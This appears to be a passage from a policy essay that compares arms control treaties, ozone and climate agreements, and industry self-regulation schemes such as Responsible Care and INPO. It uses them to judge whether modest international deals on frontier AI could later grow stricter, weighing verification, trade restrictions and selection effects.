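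So the same deal can succeed against one danger and be almost useless against another. For example, if a deal capped the computing power used to train AI models, developers might respond by spending more on running models for longer or on finding better algorithms. The cap would still help if the main danger came from very large training runs, but it would help much less if the danger came from what models can do, however developers achieve it. Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity has the same weakness because models can reason step by step.

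### The cases side by side

| Deal | What it limited | How others checked | What it left out | What followed | What else may explain this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships, and carriers more loosely | Observation and shared ship data | Number of cruisers | Cruiser limits after 8 years; all limits ended in 1936 | Lack of money, then Japan's expansion |
| Test halt, 1958 | All nuclear tests | No agreed inspections | France | Soviet Union resumed after nearly 3 years | Berlin crisis |
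| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | From a distance | Underground tests | Full ban opened for signature after 33 years, still not in force | End of the Cold War |
| Nuclear safeguards, early 1970s | Military use of civilian material | Visits to declared sites | Undeclared sites, in practice | Stricter protocol in 1997 | Discovery in Iraq after a war |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Satellites | Warheads | Inspected missile ban after 15 years; warhead cuts agreed after 19 | Gorbachev |
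| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | Ways to check | Secret Soviet programme; still no inspections | Laboratories are hard to check |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Permanent inspectorate | No class of chemical weapon | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023 | Armies placed little value on them |

These are famous cases, not a random sample, and other cases might give a different impression. The two broad promises without inspections did badly, though the test halt was useful for almost three years. The narrow deals mostly held for the things they limited. Stricter deals followed some of them, but usually after a change of leaders or a shocking discovery. These cases therefore offer little support for expecting a small AI deal to grow just because everyone keeps it.

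A better argument for small deals is that they prepared people to carry out stronger ones once politics changed. When governments wanted stronger nuclear inspections after 1991, the IAEA already existed to carry them out. Scientists who had spent decades telling explosions from earthquakes could help monitor a full test ban. The United States and the Soviet Union might have managed the INF Treaty without SALT I, but with less practice at defining and counting missiles.

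### How AI differs from missiles

Frontier AI has few important developers, which makes bargaining easier. Three governments were able to write the partial test ban in ten days. But outsiders can undermine a small deal, as France and China did with their 69 atmospheric tests. Critics would object that an American AI agreement does not bind China, the same objection that ended New START.

AI developers also have secrets much like the ones that worried Khrushchev. An inspector may learn a company's training methods, or that the company is further behind than its rivals think. Managed access worked for chemical factories partly because a company could cover a machine without hiding the chemicals that inspectors cared about. This is harder in a data centre, where the evidence an inspector needs is often the same information the company wants to keep secret.

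AI chips are the closest equivalent to missile silos. They are physical, and Harack and colleagues think governments can control them more easily than data or algorithms. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, likewise note that researchers favour limits on computing because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Satellites can help to find a large data centre, as they found silos in 1972, but they can't show what its chips are computing, just as they couldn't show how many warheads were inside a missile. What the chips compute can also change much faster than the number of warheads in a missile, because engineers can switch chips from serving customers to training a model without rebuilding anything.

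The bigger difference is that limits on AI go out of date faster. A limit on training computation weakens as algorithms improve, whereas a limit of 150 kilotons meant the same thing in 1990 as in 1974. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise computation limits as often as "every couple of months". The quickest tightening in the table took six years, counting from the discovery in Iraq. If AI automates most AI research by 2028, as some developers' leaders expect, a deal signed now has perhaps two years to become strict enough.

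The SALT II counting rule might save some of that time, since it did not require anyone to open a missile. An AI agreement could similarly count every chip in a data centre closed to inspectors as being used to train frontier models. A developer with a limit on such training would then have a good reason to let inspectors in, because each chip they could account for would no longer count towards the limit.

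## What happened to narrow deals on the environment and in industry

Governments tightened the rules that protect the ozone layer in less than three years, while they took at least six to tighten the main arms control deals. This speed makes ozone the best precedent for people who want to start small with AI. Climate treaties have grown much more slowly, and a famous safety programme in the chemical industry seems to have done little to reduce its members' pollution. Each of these arrangements included regular reports or reviews, so something else must explain why only some worked well.

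### From no cuts to a full ban

The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Scientists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy it. In 1985 governments still couldn't agree on cuts. The United States had banned most spray cans containing CFCs and wanted other countries to do the same. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its factories were far from reaching. The Vienna Convention, which governments signed that March, committed them to do research, share information and keep talking.

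In September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which turned the convention's principles into binding rules, as LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* explains. The table shows the main limits for rich countries, taken mostly from Enviropedia's *Montreal Protocol*. Halons are gases used to put out fires, and HCFCs are a less harmful replacement for CFCs.

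| Agreement | CFCs | Halons | Other chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | No cuts | No cuts | No cuts |
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% cut by 1994, 50% by 1999 | Freeze from 1992 | No cuts |
| London, 1990 | 85% cut by 1997, full ban by 2000 | 50% cut by 1995, full ban by 2000 | Carbon tetrachloride banned by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Full ban by the end of 1995 | Full ban by the end of 1993 | Carbon tetrachloride banned by the end of 1995, HCFCs by 2030 |

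Developing countries had until 2010 to meet the London terms, ten years longer than rich countries, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Rich countries also agreed in London to pay into a fund to help poorer ones switch to other chemicals.

The 1987 text made its limits easier to tighten than those in most treaties. It required governments to assess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards, using the latest science. They based the London cuts on these assessments, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Two-thirds of the members could also vote to tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covered, if they accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption. The new limits then applied to everyone, without each parliament having to approve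 them. The cuts agreed in Copenhagen in November 1992 became binding on all members the following September, according to the UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

In practice, governments have made these decisions by consensus. But a country that could lose a vote has less power to hold out than one with a veto, which the United States and China would each have under MIRI's draft AI treaty.

Governments report their own production of these chemicals, and no international inspectors search for secret factories. But CFCs mix into air that anyone can sample. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported that yearly emissions of CFC-11 had been about 13,000 tonnes higher since 2012 than before, although countries claimed to make almost none. Other scientists traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Exposing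 the cheating took about six years, which is slow compared with the pace of AI development. A hidden training run would also be harder to detect, because it leaves nothing in the air for rivals to sample from abroad.

### Why the ozone rules grew so fast

CFCs turned out to be fairly easy to replace, which may have helped the treaty grow, but the prospect of limits probably deserves some of the credit for the substitutes. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty looked more likely. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop producing CFCs.

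The United States also had an unusually strong reason to act. The EPA estimated in the 1980s that the Montreal cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth more than $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Cass Sunstein pointed out in a 2007 comparison of the ozone and climate treaties that the benefits would still have been around $1.4 trillion if the United States had made the cuts alone. A country in that position doesn't need to trust its rivals before it acts, whereas in the earlier game between two developers, each loses by holding back alone.

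Countries outside the treaty also had reasons to join, because members agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later to stop selling to them. By contrast, France and China had been able to ignore the partial test ban without losing any trade. It also helped that few companies made CFCs, so governments had few factories to watch.

New evidence also came at a useful time. In March 1988, more than 100 scientists reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over the northern hemisphere, where most people live.

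It is hard to say how much each of these things contributed, because they all happened within about three years. Murdoch and Sandler (1997) found that by 1989 many countries had cut their CFC emissions by more than the treaty then required, and that richer countries had generally cut them more. The first limits may therefore have required little that governments weren't going to do anyway. The later spread of the ban to developing countries is better evidence that the treaty mattered, since many of those countries would probably have kept using cheap CFCs without the fund and the trade rules.

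### Kyoto's binding targets

Climate negotiators tried to repeat the ozone sequence. A framework convention in 1992 set no binding targets. In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, industrialized countries agreed to cut their combined emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level on average between 2008 and 2012. Expert teams reviewed each country's figures. A country that missed its target had to make up 1.3 times the shortfall in the next period.

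A country could escape the penalty by leaving the treaty. Canada was well above its target when it announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw. The United States had signed the treaty but never ratified it.

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that participated throughout the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period complied with their targets, although nine did so only by buying credits for cuts made elsewhere. Much of the overall reduction came from the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe, most of which happened before countries agreed to the targets. Downs and colleagues warned about this kind of compliance, since it provides little evidence of whether countries would meet harder targets.

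Governments agreed on a second round of targets in 2012, but Japan and Russia refused to take new ones. So few countries ratified the second round that it took legal effect only on 31 December 2020, the day it ended.

### Paris and the five-year review

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is probably the closest existing treaty to the ratchet that supporters of modest AI deals want. Each government chooses its own target and reports on its progress. Every five years it submits a new target, which has to improve on the last. Nobody can penalize a government for missing its target.

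By October 2026, 137 countries, which produce about 85% of global emissions, had submitted their progress reports, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026). Countries were slower to submit their latest targets, which cover the period to 2035. Under the rules in UNFCCC's *Message to Parties and observers*, these were due 9 to 12 months before the yearly summit in November 2025. Just before that summit, only 60 countries, less than a third, had submitted their targets, according to UN News (2025). A year later, 163 countries had submitted them.

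The new targets imply no faster yearly emissions cuts than the previous targets for 2030, according to the International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026). An NDC is a country's pledge under the agreement. By September 2025 only 13 countries, with less than 1% of global emissions, had updated their 2030 targets, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP: New country climate plans ‘barely move needle’*.

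In its latest official assessment, published in October 2026, the UN Environment Programme compared the pledges with a path that would limit warming to about 1.8°C and bring it back to 1.5°C by 2100. That path needs emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reported that they would fall by 11% to 15% if every government kept its pledge. The pledges would therefore deliver between a quarter and a third of the necessary cut.

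Most of the targets are for 2030 or 2035, so nobody can say yet whether governments will meet them. Present policies fall short, leading to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, compared with 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges. The measured gap between policies and pledges shrank in the past year, largely because the United States had left the agreement and the UN no longer counted its pledge, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). A ratchet that depends on comparing promises with actions can therefore seem to improve when a large country gives up its promise.

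Supporters of the agreement can point to longer trends. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015, but have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. Before Paris, the UN's climate office expected emissions to rise by 20% to 48% by 2035, according to GreentechLead's *UNFCCC report shows global emissions could fall 12% by 2035*. According to Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026), the office now expects a fall of 6% from the 2019 level if governments keep their pledges, or 9% if they also meet targets that depend on conditions such as foreign aid.

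Cheaper solar panels and slower growth in China's emissions would probably have produced some of this improvement without a treaty. Most of the progress seems to have come early. The Climate Action Tracker concluded in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) that climate action had "essentially stalled for five consecutive years".

Governments haven't agreed on how to restart it. Their summit in November 2026 ended without an overall agreement, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). They also failed to agree on guidance about what future pledges should contain, as Chatterjee and Kung reported in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026). The next formal review of collective progress is in 2028.

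### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed it favourably, down from 30% ten years earlier. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme which all its members had to join. It contained more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets for cutting pollution and graded its own progress.

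King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care made its members cleaner. They used the reports American factories must file on their toxic chemical releases, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 were by 1996. Members were mostly large companies and had about a third of the plants.

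King and Lenox gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant's releases with the amount expected from a plant of its size in its part of the industry. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, possibly because they had the most to gain from a programme that made them look like everyone else.

Members did not improve faster than other companies. In one set of tests they improved more slowly. In a stricter test, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, King and Lenox found no clear effect in either direction. After 1990 the rest of the industry began to improve faster, but members kept improving at about the same rate as before.

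The comparison with non-members was essential, because the industry's total toxic releases fell by almost half over the decade. Anyone who looked only at members would have seen much cleaner factories and might have credited Responsible Care. The same mistake would be easy to make with the White House accord on AI, since all six signatories may get better at monitoring their models for unrelated reasons.

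The study's stricter test was less informative because few companies joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than non-members, and the study measured only routine pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) later estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. Companies might have tried harder to prevent accidents than to cut routine pollution because another Bhopal would have hurt them all, whereas few people notice slightly higher emissions from one factory.

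The trade association had little power over companies that made no effort, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It could expel these companies but had never done so, and antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can punish each other.

Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a single management system and introduced a compulsory security programme that outsiders had to verify, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It then required outside auditors to certify members' management systems. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* cites a federal government report that credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in the reforms.

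The weak programme did grow, but it took more than ten years and a study by outsiders who had public data on every large plant. Certification also doesn't prove that factories became cleaner, because an auditor can confirm that a company has a system for reducing pollution without confirming that pollution fell.

### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

American nuclear companies built a much tougher arrangement after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. Teams that include experts from other companies visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reads them out to the companies' chief executives at a private meeting. The industry's shared insurer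 requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when setting premiums.

INPO can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can close a plant, so a company with a poor grade risks a shutdown as well as embarrassment. King and Lenox wrote that INPO had twice given its assessment to the agency, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown.

The sociologist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judged INPO highly successful in making plants safer. His title refers to the companies' fear that one more serious accident could destroy the industry. According to King and Lenox, Rees also thought INPO benefited from having few members, from regulation that reduced competition between them, and from the agency in the background, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

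American plants became more reliable in the 1980s, but it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed. Every company joined, so there are no non-members for comparison. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. In this respect, the evidence that INPO worked is weaker than King and Lenox's evidence that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution.

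INPO also missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as did government inspectors. In 2002, workers there discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

AI developers share some of the nuclear companies' interests, because a disaster at one developer could bring strict rules for all of them. But most nuclear companies in the 1980s had local monopolies, so an engineer could teach another company how to run its reactor better without losing a customer. An Anthropic engineer who showed OpenAI how to train models more safely might give away something valuable. Also, although the nuclear regulator can shut down a reactor, Congress hasn't given any agency the power to shut down a frontier developer's work. Embedded evaluators could visit developers and grade them, but they couldn't replace the threat of a shutdown.

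### Ambitious pledges that aren't legally binding

The ozone and Kyoto treaties were binding, but governments have sometimes achieved more with non-binding promises. In *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments*, an edited book of 14 case studies, Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff (1998) found that governments mostly complied with binding commitments, often because they had promised only what they already knew they could do. When governments were unsure how hard a target would be to meet, they were willing to promise more if the promise was not binding.

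The effort to reduce pollution in the North Sea is one of the best examples. Progress under binding agreements from the 1970s had been slow. In 1987 ministers from the surrounding countries pledged in a political declaration to cut several kinds of pollution by about half by 1995. They met every few years to compare results. Most countries made large cuts in toxic metals and phosphorus but missed the target for nitrogen, which comes mostly from farms and is harder to control.

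Governments made a similar choice about nitrogen oxides, which help cause acid rain. A binding treaty in 1988 required them only to keep emissions at or below the 1987 level. At the same time, 12 European countries signed a non-binding declaration that they would cut emissions by about 30%. Several missed this target, but even a 15% cut exceeded what the binding treaty required.

Unlike Amodei's promise to stop, these pledges contained numbers and dates, and governments reviewed the results. Victor and colleagues thought such regular reviews were especially useful when nobody knows at the start what is achievable, which is true of AI safety.

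*Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala 2005) distinguishes an agreement's legal form from its depth and from its arrangements for monitoring and enforcement. Governments can trade these against each other. If negotiators insist on a legally binding text, cautious governments may respond by weakening the targets or the monitoring, and the agreement may then change behavior less than an openly nonbinding pledge would have.

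This suggests that the White House accord's voluntary status is one of its smaller faults. A binding version with the same wording would still let each company choose its own auditor and keep the findings private. If negotiators could get only one improvement, they would probably do better to ask for published findings than for legal force. They would eventually want both, because a company can withdraw from a voluntary pledge at any time.

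Ambitious pledges with regular reviews have worked much less well under the Paris Agreement than they did for the North Sea. The North Sea countries were a small group of rich neighbours whose voters cared about pollution, while the Paris Agreement covers almost every government in the world, including many that depend on income from oil and coal. Frontier AI developers are also few in number, but a deal would restrain their main product, which makes them more like the oil exporters.

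### Easy problems attract good terms

Any comparison of deals has a selection problem, because governments and companies choose what they sign. If they accept inspectors and strict terms mainly where the problem is easy to solve, deals with inspectors will look successful even if the inspectors have no effect.

Suppose there are 100 environmental problems, 40 easy and 60 hard. Governments accept outside checks on 30 of the easy ones but only 12 of the hard ones. Suppose also that, with or without checks, deals grow stricter in 80% of the easy cases and 25% of the hard ones.

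| | Checked deals that grew | Unchecked deals that grew |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 24 of 30 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Hard problems | 3 of 12 (25%) | 12 of 48 (25%) |
| All problems | 27 of 42 (64%) | 20 of 58 (34%) |

Comparing deals on equally hard problems avoids the mistake of concluding from the bottom row alone that checks almost double a deal's chance of growing. In real life, though, researchers often disagree about how hard a problem was, and they can be tempted to call it easy because governments solved it.

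Under the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, European countries and Canada promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30% by 1993. Countries that ratified it made large cuts. But when Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005) accounted for the fact that countries had chosen whether to join, they could not detect any effect of the treaty. The countries that signed would apparently have cut emissions anyway.

Selection can also make a scheme look worse than it is. Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. King and Lenox reduced this problem by comparing chemical companies only with other chemical companies, and by looking at changes in pollution as well as its level.

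### Which conditions went with growth

The main cases differ in several ways at once.

| Deal | Did it become stricter? | Could outsiders see a breach? | What did a party lose by refusing to cooperate? | Was compliance cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, in under three years | Yes, though sometimes years later | Trade in the chemicals | Fairly, once substitutes existed |
| Kyoto | No | Yes | Very little, since it could leave | No |
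| Paris | Only slightly since 2021 | Mostly | Very little | Increasingly |
| Responsible Care | Yes, after more than ten years | Partly, from public pollution data | Almost nothing at first | It varied |
| INPO | Yes | Other companies and the regulator could | Cheaper insurance, and possibly its plant | Fairly, since safe plants also run more reliably |

The ozone agreement and INPO did best, and in both, parties that refused to cooperate had something to lose. Similarly, according to the Tuck School of Business, King thinks effective industry schemes usually have pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum where members can negotiate new rules.

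This pattern can't show which conditions were necessary, because there are only five cases and at least as many possible explanations. Compliance was also fairly cheap in both of the most successful cases. The table is consistent with the view that cheap substitutes explain almost everything about ozone and that the trade rules deserve no credit.

The cases are better evidence of what is not enough than of what works, because a single clear failure can show that a measure is not enough. Kyoto's checks showed that Canada was missing its target, and Canada withdrew. The Paris Agreement schedules reviews and requires each pledge to go further than the last, yet five years of reviews have hardly changed the expected warming. An AI deal with embedded evaluators and a review every six months could easily achieve as little if developers lose nothing by failing to make progress.

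A small AI deal would therefore have a better chance of growing if developers outside it lost access to something they needed. Chip makers and cloud companies could agree to sell large amounts of computing power only to developers that accept evaluators, much as members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading CFCs with outsiders. Governments would probably have to require this, because suppliers want customers and antitrust law may not let them jointly refuse to sell. The restriction would work less well against a country that makes its own chips.

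Making compliance cheap is harder. Nobody has yet found an AI equivalent of the chemicals that replaced CFCs, which would be a way to build models that are much safer, equally useful and only slightly more expensive. DuPont's history suggests that companies look harder for substitutes when they expect limits, so even a modest deal might help if developers believed that stricter terms were coming.
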